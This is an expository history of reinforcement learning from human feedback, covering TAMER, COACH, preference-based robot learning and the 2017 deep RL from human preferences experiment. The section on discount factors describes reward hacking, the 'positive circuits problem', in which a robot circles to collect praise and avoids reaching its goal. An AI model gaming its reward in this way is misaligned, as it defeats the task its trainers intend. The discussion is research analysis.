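The best autonomous program eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents. Knox and Stone suspected that the gap came from the way their algorithm updated its weights, or from a linear model too simple to represent what a trainer wants. TAMER did learn faster, but how much faster depended partly on which rival they compared it with. Another version of the relational method had reached about 42 lines by the third game, but it was rejected because by the fifth game it had lost what it had learned.

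Tetris has a built-in score, so it was a convenient test but a poor example of what human reward is for. A person's judgement matters most when there is no score. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) then applied TAMER to a task of that kind, using Nexi, a wheeled robot at MIT. Breazeal had worked on the Sophie experiments, so the paper joined two lines of research that had started from different ideas of what a reward meant.

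Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it sensed only the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the floor. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Nexi learned five behaviours with the same algorithm. It learned to go up to the object, to keep a conversational distance of about two feet from it, and to turn its back on it. It also learned to swivel from side to side in a "tantrum" unless the object was in front of it, and to move as if the object were a magnet pushing it from behind. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 5 and 10 minutes each.

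This shows that the method could work on a robot, but not that ordinary people could use it, because Knox was the only trainer. Even he failed in several sessions, most often because the object had moved out of range of the cameras tracking it. The robot went on acting as if the object were still in its last known place, so Knox was rewarding and punishing behaviour based on the wrong position. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved the problem.

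### Why generosity is a problem

When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9, so rewards well into the future still count. By this time, systems that learned from human reward mostly used lower values: 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. TAMER's inventors identified this pattern and offered a justification for it in 2012. In a longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) linked the pattern to the generosity that Thomaz and colleagues had seen.

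They first checked how common the habit was. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in two earlier studies, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these people had trained Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

Now suppose that a robot has to reach a goal, that the attempt ends when it gets there, and that the trainer praises it along the way. If the robot can walk in a circle and collect an average reward of $r$ per step, walking in that circle forever is worth

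$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.7, the circle is worth about 1.7, and a trainer can easily make the goal worth more. At 0.99, the circle is worth 50. At 1, the sum is infinite and exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. A far-sighted robot will therefore avoid the goal, because arriving would end the praise. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem. It is a form of reward hacking in which the trainer's generous praise creates the loophole.

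To test the idea, Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and ran reinforcement learning on each. All 19 produced the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. But those people had been training a short-sighted agent, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone recruited new trainers online to guide a robot through a small maze to water, with a different discount factor for each group. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers of the far-sighted robots did adapt, and most gave more negative than positive reward, but the change was seldom large enough. Of the 42 trainers' reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that a fully far-sighted agent would have circled forever.

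Letting the task continue past the goal solved the problem. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and carried on collecting reward, so it no longer lost out by arriving. Discount factors up to 0.99 then worked about equally well, but looking further ahead helped when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route just before the water. Of the 19 robots that had learned the task with a discount factor of 0.99, nine found another way round, and none of those with a factor below 0.9 did. Unlike the short-sighted robots, which had learned a series of approved moves, the far-sighted ones had learned something about where they were supposed to end up. But this solution depended on recalculating the value of every square in a 30-square maze many times a second. Performance dropped sharply with a method better suited to large problems, which concentrates on squares near the robot. Praise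 had made the squares the robot had visited look attractive, while squares it had never seen still had a value of zero.

Standard RLHF avoids this problem because each episode ends after one answer and one score, so the model can't loop to collect more reward. Raising every score by the same amount would not change the best policy. In this respect RLHF is closer to TAMER than its name suggests, since it maximizes the predicted score for a whole answer and leaves the rater to think about consequences. This protection weakens when a model acts over many steps and receives a score at each.

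### Feedback as a comment on progress

TAMER assumes that a good move is worth the same praise whoever makes it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. For the first two rounds, each participant saw a bad dog that walked straight over the green, an "alright" dog that took a detour, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. Every dog then took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on its first step averaged +9.8 from participants who had seen the bad dog, −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog, and −18.3 from those who had already seen the same detour twice.

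MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback follows what reinforcement learning calls the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the learner can expect from state $s$ if it behaves as usual, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. Say the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. For a dog that usually takes the bad route, the detour has an advantage of +5. For a dog that usually takes the best one, the advantage is −5. The formula also accounts for Cobot's satisfied users, because the advantage of a good action shrinks to zero once the learner takes it every time. It fits the third group less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people punished it at least as hard as the good dog that had slipped. They seem to have been reacting to a lack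 of progress as well as to a change in behaviour.

The learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the trainer at all. It applies each piece of feedback $f$ directly to the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and the last term is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and criticism the opposite way. The algorithms commonly used in the last stage of RLHF have a similar update, but they estimate the advantage from a reward model's scores, whereas COACH takes it from the person's feedback.

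One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects, and each took less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it kept forgetting what it had learned. The problem lies in its update rule. If a burst of button presses has led the model to predict a reward of 5 for staying still, and the trainer then gives a single approving press, worth 1, the error is −4 and the model lowers its prediction. The praise therefore makes staying still less likely, whereas with COACH praise always makes a behaviour more likely. COACH's inventors ran the comparison with a single expert trainer, so it shows little about how ordinary users would fare, but the fault in TAMER follows from its update rule and doesn't depend on that experiment.

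### TAMER and a modern reward model

TAMER's central component is recognizably a reward model. It predicts how people would rate behaviour they haven't judged, and the agent chooses actions with high predicted ratings. Knox and Stone had a working version nine years before the 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences led by Christiano. Christiano and his coauthors acknowledged that TAMER also learned a reward function, though in much simpler tasks. COACH appeared only in 2017, so it is better evidence that robotics and alignment researchers faced the same problem than that alignment methods came from robotics.

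The two kinds of model differ in how the agent uses them. A Tetris piece has at most 34 possible placements, so TAMER can score each one and take the best. No program can list every possible answer to a question, so RLHF trains a policy to produce high-scoring answers. A language model can still use TAMER's greedy choice if it first generates a list of candidates. WebGPT did this when it generated 64 answers and selected the one its reward model scored highest.

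A TAMER trainer also has to be present while the agent learns. The timing of a press determines which action it labels, so a distracted trainer labels the wrong one. A trainer who is watching can also immediately punish the agent for exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Nobody watches this way in the last stage of standard RLHF, so developers rely instead on the penalty for moving away from the original model.

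The two approaches differ most in what people supply. TAMER treats each button press as a number and tries to reproduce it, so anything that shifts the trainer's scale also distorts the model. Trainers are generous, get bored, raise their standards as the agent improves, and praise a poor move by a weak agent that they would punish in a good one. In the other approach, a person compares two recorded attempts side by side, which requires no such scale and can be done without being present when the agent makes them.

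## The algorithms compared: choosing between two behaviours

Swarm robotics tries to get useful work out of large numbers of small, cheap and sometimes unreliable robots. The teaching methods described so far are hard to apply here, because someone who knows what the swarm should achieve may not know what a single robot should do at any given moment. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) compares the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets something done. An expert who doesn't know what the individual robot should do cannot write a reward for it, and can hardly take its place in the swarm to demonstrate. But the expert can often watch two attempts and say which was better.

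Practising in a simulator, the usual way to spare people and machines, also works badly for swarms. The computation a simulation needs grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make its predictions inaccurate. Akrour and colleagues at the University of Paris-Sud therefore wanted a method that could run on the robots themselves and would need between a few dozen and a couple of hundred judgements from the expert.

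### Demonstrate, rank, learn, search

Their algorithm repeats four steps. The robot first demonstrates a policy by following it for a fixed time while the expert watches. The expert then ranks this run against earlier ones. The algorithm uses all the rankings so far to learn a utility function, which gives any run a score. Finally, the robot searches for a policy with a higher score to demonstrate next. Because the robot does the demonstrating, the expert sees only movements that the robot's body can make, so the correspondence problem does not arise.

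The algorithm scores a run using the robot's log of its own sensor readings and motor commands, because a small robot without a simulator has no informative features like those of Abbeel and Ng's car, not even its distance from an obstacle. The algorithm groups similar log entries into clusters and describes a run by the share of time the robot spent in each. The utility of a run is a weighted sum of these shares, $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the list of shares and $w$ is the list of weights.

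The weights come from a max-margin problem:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu_i - w \cdot \mu_j \ \ge\ 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

For each pair in which the expert preferred run $i$ to run $j$, one condition requires run $i$ to score at least 1 more than run $j$. If it falls short, the slack $\xi_{ij}$ is the size of the shortfall, and $C$ sets how heavily it counts. The first term favours the smallest weights that satisfy the rankings.

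Suppose there are only two clusters, "facing a wall" and "in the open". One run has time shares of (0.8, 0.2), another has (0.3, 0.7), and the expert prefers the run that spent more time in the open. Subtracting the first list from the second gives (−0.5, 0.5). If we ignore slack, the condition is

$$-0.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 \ge 1$$

and the smallest weights that satisfy it are (−1, 1). The two runs then score −0.6 and 0.4, exactly 1 apart. A new run with shares of (0.1, 0.9) scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the algorithm ranks it above both, although the expert has never seen it.

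This is a reward model learned from comparisons, as in RLHF, but with a different measure of error. The max-margin penalty is zero once the preferred run is ahead by 1, whereas the error under the Bradley-Terry model keeps shrinking as the lead grows but never reaches zero. The larger difference is that this method describes behaviour by time shares, which don't record order, so a robot that reaches its goal and then wanders off can get the same score as one that wanders first and finishes at the goal.

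In the search step, the algorithm makes random changes to the small neural network that controls the robot, and the robot tries out each variant with nobody watching. In the maze experiment below, the robot tried seven variants in each of ten rounds, or 70 runs for every one that the expert saw. The learned utility filtered out the unpromising variants.

The utility alone does not reward exploration, because any situation absent from the demonstrated runs has a weight of zero. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for runs that differ from those the expert has already seen. The penalty in RLHF does the opposite, keeping the policy close to where it started. The two methods differ because a language model can already write when RLHF begins, while a robot with random settings does little worth preserving.

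### What the first experiments measured

In the maze, the robot had to reach the far end using eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked alike. It succeeded after 39 demonstrations on average. A baseline without a learned utility, which searched using only the expert's preferences, needed 140. In another experiment, two robots with the same controller had to explore an arena while staying close together, although their sensors could hardly tell a robot from an obstacle. The learned utility reduced the number of questions to the expert in this task by a factor of about ten.

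The expert in these experiments was a computer program. In the maze, it preferred whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and it declared a tie when the difference was small. Akrour and colleagues also simulated the robots to make the results reproducible, although their method was meant to work without a simulator. The figures of 39 and 140 are therefore the numbers of answers the algorithms needed from a judge that never got tired or changed its mind.

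Learning a utility also did not always help. On a four-by-four grid, an algorithm that ignored the expert and looked only for new behaviours found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, while preference-based policy learning needed about 30. The same algorithm did worse than the baseline in the maze, where there was far more to explore.

Akrour and colleagues also noted, at the end of the paper, that a person who prefers one run to another may be reacting to only part of it. Runs in the maze could last 2,000 steps, and a ranking did not show which steps had led to the preference.

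### Comparing short clips

One remedy is to show the expert less of each behaviour. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare two short clips that began in the same situation, so neither policy benefited from an easier start. They called this kind of question a trajectory preference query. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, but those for balancing a bicycle lasted 300, or a few seconds of riding.

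Wilson and colleagues, at Oregon State University, did not learn a reward at all. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done. Let $d(\xi, \theta)$ be the average distance between a clip $\xi$ and the runs that a target policy $\theta$ would produce from the same start. The distance adds up the differences in state and action at each step. The probability that the expert prefers clip $\xi_i$ to clip $\xi_j$ is then

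$$P(\xi_i \text{ preferred to } \xi_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j, \theta) - d(\xi_i, \theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ sets how unreliable the expert is. If $\xi_i$ is 2 units away from the target behaviour, $\xi_j$ is 3 units away and $\sigma$ is 1, the expert prefers $\xi_i$ about 84% of the time. When the clips are equally far away, the choice is a coin toss.

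The algorithm maintains a probability distribution over possible target policies. The distribution starts broad, and a Bayesian update after each answer raises the probability of the policies that would have made that answer likely. When someone needs a policy to use, the algorithm draws a large sample from the distribution and takes the most probable policy in the sample.

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the formula turns a difference into a probability of choice, but the difference is in resemblance rather than quality. An agent that reached the goal by an unexpected route would get little credit. The assumption suits a task with one right way of moving, such as balancing a pole, but would suit language much less well because two good answers to the same question may share almost no words.

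### Choosing which question to ask

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. It provides much less if the clips look alike or the answer is obvious in advance. In active query selection, the algorithm chooses the questions whose answers are expected to provide the most information.

Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which pair of clips to ask the expert to compare. The first draws two policies from the current distribution, runs both from the same start, and shows the expert the clips if they differ enough. The second generates a set of candidate pairs, estimates how far the expert's answer to each would shift the distribution, and asks about the pair with the largest expected shift. The second method usually did slightly better, but took about ten times as much computation.

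They compared both with random questions on four standard problems. In one, mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. On this problem, 50 questions chosen for their expected shift did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many policies for this task behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and later questions tended to repeat earlier ones. In two of the other problems, choosing the questions barely helped. For a two-link robot that had to swing up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough.

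The expert was again a program. It knew the target policy and compared each clip with what that policy would have done, using the distance measure that the learner assumed. It made occasional mistakes, but only of the kind the learner's model allowed for. The results therefore show that the algorithm works if its assumptions about people are right, but they don't show whether those assumptions are right.

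In *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) instead chose questions to find a good policy. Accurate knowledge of the expert's preferences was useful only as far as it helped with that, and knowing exactly how the expert would rank two bad runs helps little. The expert compares each new run only with the best one so far, and so has to watch just one run per question.

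After a few answers, many different sets of weights are still consistent with everything the expert has said. The 2011 algorithm picked the max-margin weights and ignored the rest. APRIL's selection rule takes all of them into account through a quantity called the expected utility of selection:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w \cdot u,\ w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\right]$$

Here $u$ describes the candidate run, $u_{\text{best}}$ describes the best run so far, and the average is over all the weights that remain possible.

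Suppose two sets of weights are still possible and equally likely, and the best run so far scores 0.4 under both. Candidate A scores 0.5 under both. Candidate B scores 1.0 under one and −0.5 under the other, an average of 0.25. If B turns out to be bad, the expert will reject it and keep the current best, so the expected score after showing B is (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 after showing A. The rule therefore picks B, despite its lower average.

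Averaging over every possible set of weights takes too much computation, so APRIL approximates the average. For each of the two answers the expert might give, it solves the max-margin problem assuming that answer, and uses the solution to represent all the weights consistent with that answer. It also estimates how likely each answer is.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car and on a simulated course of cancer treatment, again using a fixed rule in place of the expert. In both cases, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after receiving only 15 answers of "better" or "worse". Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy sooner, after about seven rounds for the car and two for the treatment, but it started with an expert's demonstration, which APRIL did not have.

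The standard three-stage outline of RLHF has no step for selecting queries, so people compare whatever answers the model writes. Query selection matters most when each human judgement is harder to obtain than computation, as when an expert must watch a robot and then carry it back to its starting point.

### When the judge makes mistakes

APRIL treated every answer as correct. That assumption failed as soon as the group tried the method on a physical robot, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), reported. They replaced it with a simple model of error. Let $z$ be the true difference in utility between two runs. If $z$ is larger than some threshold $\delta$, the expert always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer is

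$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, an expert facing a difference of 0.1 is right 60% of the time, and one facing a difference of 0.4 is right 90% of the time.

Nobody knows a person's threshold in advance, so the algorithm averages over all values up to a chosen maximum. It also assumes the threshold can change from one answer to the next, because with a single fixed threshold, one large mistake could make the expert's true preferences look impossible. Two runs were sometimes equally useless, so the researchers let the expert answer that neither was better.

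The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine with a camera. It had to find a stationary robot with its lights on and line up with it, as robots in a swarm would do before docking. The researchers simplified the task to five movements and 16 situations, defined by the distance and direction of the lights. They also gave the robot a model of how its movements would change the situation. After each run, the judge triggered the robot's front sensors to signal "better" or its rear sensors to signal "worse".

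In all five training sessions, the robot reached its goal after five judgements. In one session the judge preferred the wrong run. The utility then gave its highest weight to having nothing in sight, and the robot went astray, but it recovered one judgement later. The feedback came from real people, but they were the researchers themselves, and they called the task easy.

In the accompanying simulations, reported in *Interactive Robot Education* (also 2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag varied both how reliable a simulated judge was and how reliable the learner assumed it to be. Somewhat unexpectedly, the judge made more mistakes when the learner underestimated its reliability, even though its competence had not changed. Such a learner draws weaker conclusions from each answer, so it improves slowly and keeps showing poor runs that are hard to tell apart, which are the ones a judge is most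 likely to get wrong. People comparing two behaviours do not have to keep a consistent rating scale, but the quality of their answers still depends on what the learner shows them.

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) used the same error model on larger problems. In simulation, their method learned to balance a pole on a cart after an average of two comparisons, whereas Wilson and colleagues' method had needed about 15. It also trained Nao, a humanoid robot, to reach a target position such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when the task had 13 states and 24 when it had 20. Each figure is based on only five runs. The increase suggests that the method would have struggled with movements that need a much finer description.

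### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Cheng's group, the other one to propose preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, came to it from the study of preferences in machine learning. The same four researchers, at two German universities, developed the idea into a general theory in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012). They objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. One of their examples was an earlier study of cancer treatment, which had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. No one could say why it should be −60 and not −600, though such numbers strongly influence which treatment the algorithm recommends.

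Chess commentators rate moves without such numbers, using symbols that range from "blunder" to "excellent move". The symbols rank the moves but don't measure how much better one is than another.

The framework starts with trajectories. A person who sees two of them may prefer one, be indifferent between them, or be unable to compare them. For example, someone may be unable to choose between a treatment that shrinks a tumour and one that is easier on the patient, without thinking the two are equally good. The trajectories therefore have only a partial order.

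An agent, however, has to choose between policies, and a policy can lead to many trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares policies by their average reward, which requires numerical rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead used a form of stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or a better one.

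Suppose a treatment can end in four ways, each judged on tumour control and side effects. Outcome A is bad on both measures, and D is good on both. B is good only on tumour control and C only on side effects, so B and C are not comparable. The probabilities below come from the paper's illustration, which used abstract outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability, policy 1 | Probability, policy 2 | This or better, policy 1 | This or better, policy 2 |
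|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Policy 1 does at least as well as policy 2 in every row of the last two columns, so it dominates without anyone having to decide whether B is worse than C. If policy 2 had done better in row B and worse in row C, neither would have dominated. A problem can therefore have several best policies, and the framework leaves the choice between them open.

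To turn this into an algorithm, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared single actions. Starting from a given state, a simulator tries one action and follows the current policy to the end, then does the same for another action. If one action leads to the better outcome significantly more often over repeated runs, the pair becomes a training example. The algorithm learns from many such examples to rank all the actions available in any state.

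Comparing actions in pairs has an advantage over looking for the single best action, because a pair can be informative even when no action is clearly the best overall. In a version of the mountain car with nine levels of throttle, the pairwise method could learn from 54% of the states it sampled, compared with 15% for a method that needed a clear best action.

They also returned to the cancer problem. The algorithm chose among four monthly doses for 1,000 simulated patients over six months. Survival counted as better than death. If a patient survived under both treatments, one was preferable only if its peak side effects and final tumour size were both no worse. Among 200 new simulated patients, the death rate was lower under the learned policy than under any constant dose or random dosing. All the preferences came from the simulated outcomes, without a human judge.

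RLHF has more in common with the approach of Akrour and colleagues, which also fits a score to comparisons and then searches for behaviour that scores well. The most distinctive feature of the German framework, that it can leave two behaviours unranked, has no counterpart in standard RLHF. A reward model gives every answer a number, so it can always rank two answers, even when one is kinder, the other is more accurate, and a thoughtful person would decline to choose.

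### Ratings from a person, and only when needed

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) at the Technical University of Darmstadt thought that comparisons gathered too little information from people. Ranking a new attempt against the best so far yields only one bit, they pointed out, whereas psychologists had estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies in a single respect, such as loudness. People can also express a strong preference with a numerical rating, but not with a comparison. The group therefore returned to numerical feedback, as in TAMER, but had the expert rate finished attempts instead of reacting while the robot moved.

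They treated such ratings as noisy and included the noise in the model. A robot's attempt produces an outcome $o$, a short list of features chosen in advance, such as how close the robot came to a target. The reward model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a reward for any outcome and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty $\sigma(o)$ grows with the distance between $o$ and the outcomes the expert has already rated.

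The robot uses the predicted rewards to improve its policy by reinforcement learning. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm picks out the most promising outcome and asks the expert to rate it only if

$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sqrt{\beta}} > \lambda$$

where $\beta$ is the estimated variance of the noise in the expert's ratings and $\lambda$ is a threshold that the researchers set. When the model's uncertainty is small compared with the expert's own inconsistency, another rating would add little.

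The policy and the reward model have to develop together. If a reward model is fitted only to a beginner's attempts, its predictions about good attempts are guesses. Because predicted rewards are reliable only near attempts that the expert has rated, Daniel and colleagues chose a learning algorithm that limits how far each new policy can move from the previous one. The algorithm measures this distance with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, as does the penalty in RLHF. RLHF measures the distance from a fixed starting model instead of the latest policy, but both methods help keep the policy from moving to behaviour where the reward model is unreliable.

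Daniel and colleagues used the method to teach a real robot to grasp a box, a task for which engineers had found it surprisingly hard to write a good reward. They then used the reward model to teach the robot to grasp a pestle. This gave some support to the hope behind inverse reinforcement learning that a learned reward would carry over to new situations. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (2015), Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues added a new rule for choosing which attempts to rate and tried it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

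Apart from its use of ratings, this method is the closest in structure to RLHF of those described here. It has a separate reward model, a policy that learns from the model's predictions, and a person who judges only a small sample of the policy's behaviour. The algorithm of Akrour and colleagues is closer to RLHF in the kind of feedback the person gives. By 2014, publications on robot learning contained all the main parts of RLHF, though no single system combined them in the form used for language models.

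### Complex behaviour and ordinary people

These systems were small. Most of their utilities and reward models used a short list of features or a set of clusters, and the tasks were balancing a pole, crossing a maze, lining up with a light or closing a hand. They also used few comparisons, which was an advantage when an expert had to make them, but it meant that nobody had found out what the methods could do with many more.

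There was even less evidence about learning from people's preferences. Programs supplied the preferences in the maze, mountain car, bicycle and cancer-simulation experiments. In the e-puck experiment, the researchers judged the robot themselves, knowing how the algorithm would use their answers. People with no background in computing had trained TAMER, but with rewards rather than comparisons. None of the preference-based experiments described here had shown an agent learning complex behaviour from the choices of non-experts, which the 2017 experiment led by Christiano attempted to do.

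## The 2017 experiment and the move to language models

By 2017, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, could master video games, but an agent might need hundreds or thousands of hours of play. No person could watch and reward that much play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train such agents on the judgements of ordinary people, using as few as possible. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and three at DeepMind, owned by Google.

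In their system, the agent acted in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm improved its policy using rewards from a reward model. The software showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person marked one clip as better, called a tie, or clicked "can't tell". The software kept refitting the reward model to the answers collected so far. These processes ran asynchronously, so the agent kept practising with the current reward model while the person was deciding.

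The reward model predicts a reward $\hat{r}$ for each moment, and a clip's score is the sum over its moments:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred to clip 2}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat{r}(o^i_t, a^i_t)$$

Here $o^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the observation and action at time $t$ in clip $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $R$ as the hidden score. The person judges only whole clips, but fitting $R$ to those judgments assigns a reward to each moment. If people keep choosing clips in which an enemy ship explodes, $R$ fits their choices best when it gives explosions a high reward, wherever in the clip they occur.

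The system measured error with the cross-entropy loss, the same negative logarithm used to fit reward models for language. It counted a tie as half towards each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers. A judge could therefore decline to rank two clips, as in the framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues, but the reward model still scored both.

People also press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the probability that someone picks a clip scoring 10 points lower than the other is almost zero, so one such slip produces an error of 10 and has a large effect on the model. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. Every choice then has a probability of at least 5%, and the same slip produces an error of about 3.

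They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and used the average of their predictions as the reward. To choose the questions, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the person those on which the models' predictions differed most.

A simulator's design can reveal the goal by accident. A robot's run normally ends when it falls over, and an Atari game shows the score on the screen. The researchers removed these early endings and blacked out the scores so that an agent could learn what to do only from the comparisons.

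### Robots, games and a backflip

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also had a program make the comparisons using the real reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a reward. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, people clearly outdid the program. The researchers had told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

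The experiment provides less evidence about human teachers than about the algorithm. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and on two of the eight robot tasks an author gave the answers because time was short. On the other tasks, contractors who did not know the algorithm gave the answers, but they had detailed guidance, given in the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to judge first by the rightward movement of the robot's centre and use its height to break ties. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before judging it. The experiment therefore tested whether non-experts could apply the researchers' criteria by eye much more than it tested whether an agent could discover what people want.

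The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually came near it, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but did not catch up. The researchers also collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. On most games these worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's answers.

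Two games stood out. In Q\*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained with human feedback did better than one trained with the ordinary algorithm. An agent driving at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns a reward to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards passing.

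This feedback covered less than 1% of what the agents did. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, or 0.55%.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave all the feedback for these three behaviours themselves, so the backflip shows that the method could learn a complex behaviour, but not that a non-expert could have taught it.

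Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long rallies. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, but on Atari neither was consistently better. Choosing the comparisons on which the reward models disagreed most made results worse on some tasks.

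"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, and the cost of computing for an Atari run at about $25. Because the two costs were similar, cutting the number of questions further would have saved little, which helps to explain why choosing questions carefully mattered less than it had in robotics.

### What the authors said they owed

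Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, *APRIL* and *Programming by Feedback*. They wrote that their method of asking for feedback "closely follows" the trajectory preference queries of Wilson and colleagues, except that their own clips did not have to start from the same situation. They used the reward model's uncertainty to select questions, much as Daniel and colleagues had, and called their version a crude approximation. Ideally they would have chosen questions by the expected value of the answer, as *APRIL* did, but they left this to future work.

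These statements are much better evidence of influence than resemblance alone. They link the question format, the learning of a reward from comparisons and the method of choosing questions to specific academic papers on robot learning. Authors also have little reason to exaggerate how closely their algorithm follows someone else's.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Akrour's group had controlled systems with at most four degrees of freedom, whereas the 2017 agents controlled bodies with dozens or learned from the images on a game screen. Short clips made this practical. The team estimated that it collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time.

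The paper's arXiv preprint and its conference proceedings version describe earlier work differently. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues distinguish TAMER only by its much simpler tasks, in which an agent could learn the desired policy relatively quickly. In the proceedings, they add that TAMER learns from ratings instead of comparisons and requires the person to watch the agent as it behaves. They also write there that Wilson's method was "never tested with real human feedback", whereas in the preprint they say only that the feedback was synthetic and that it was unclear whether the method could work with real people.

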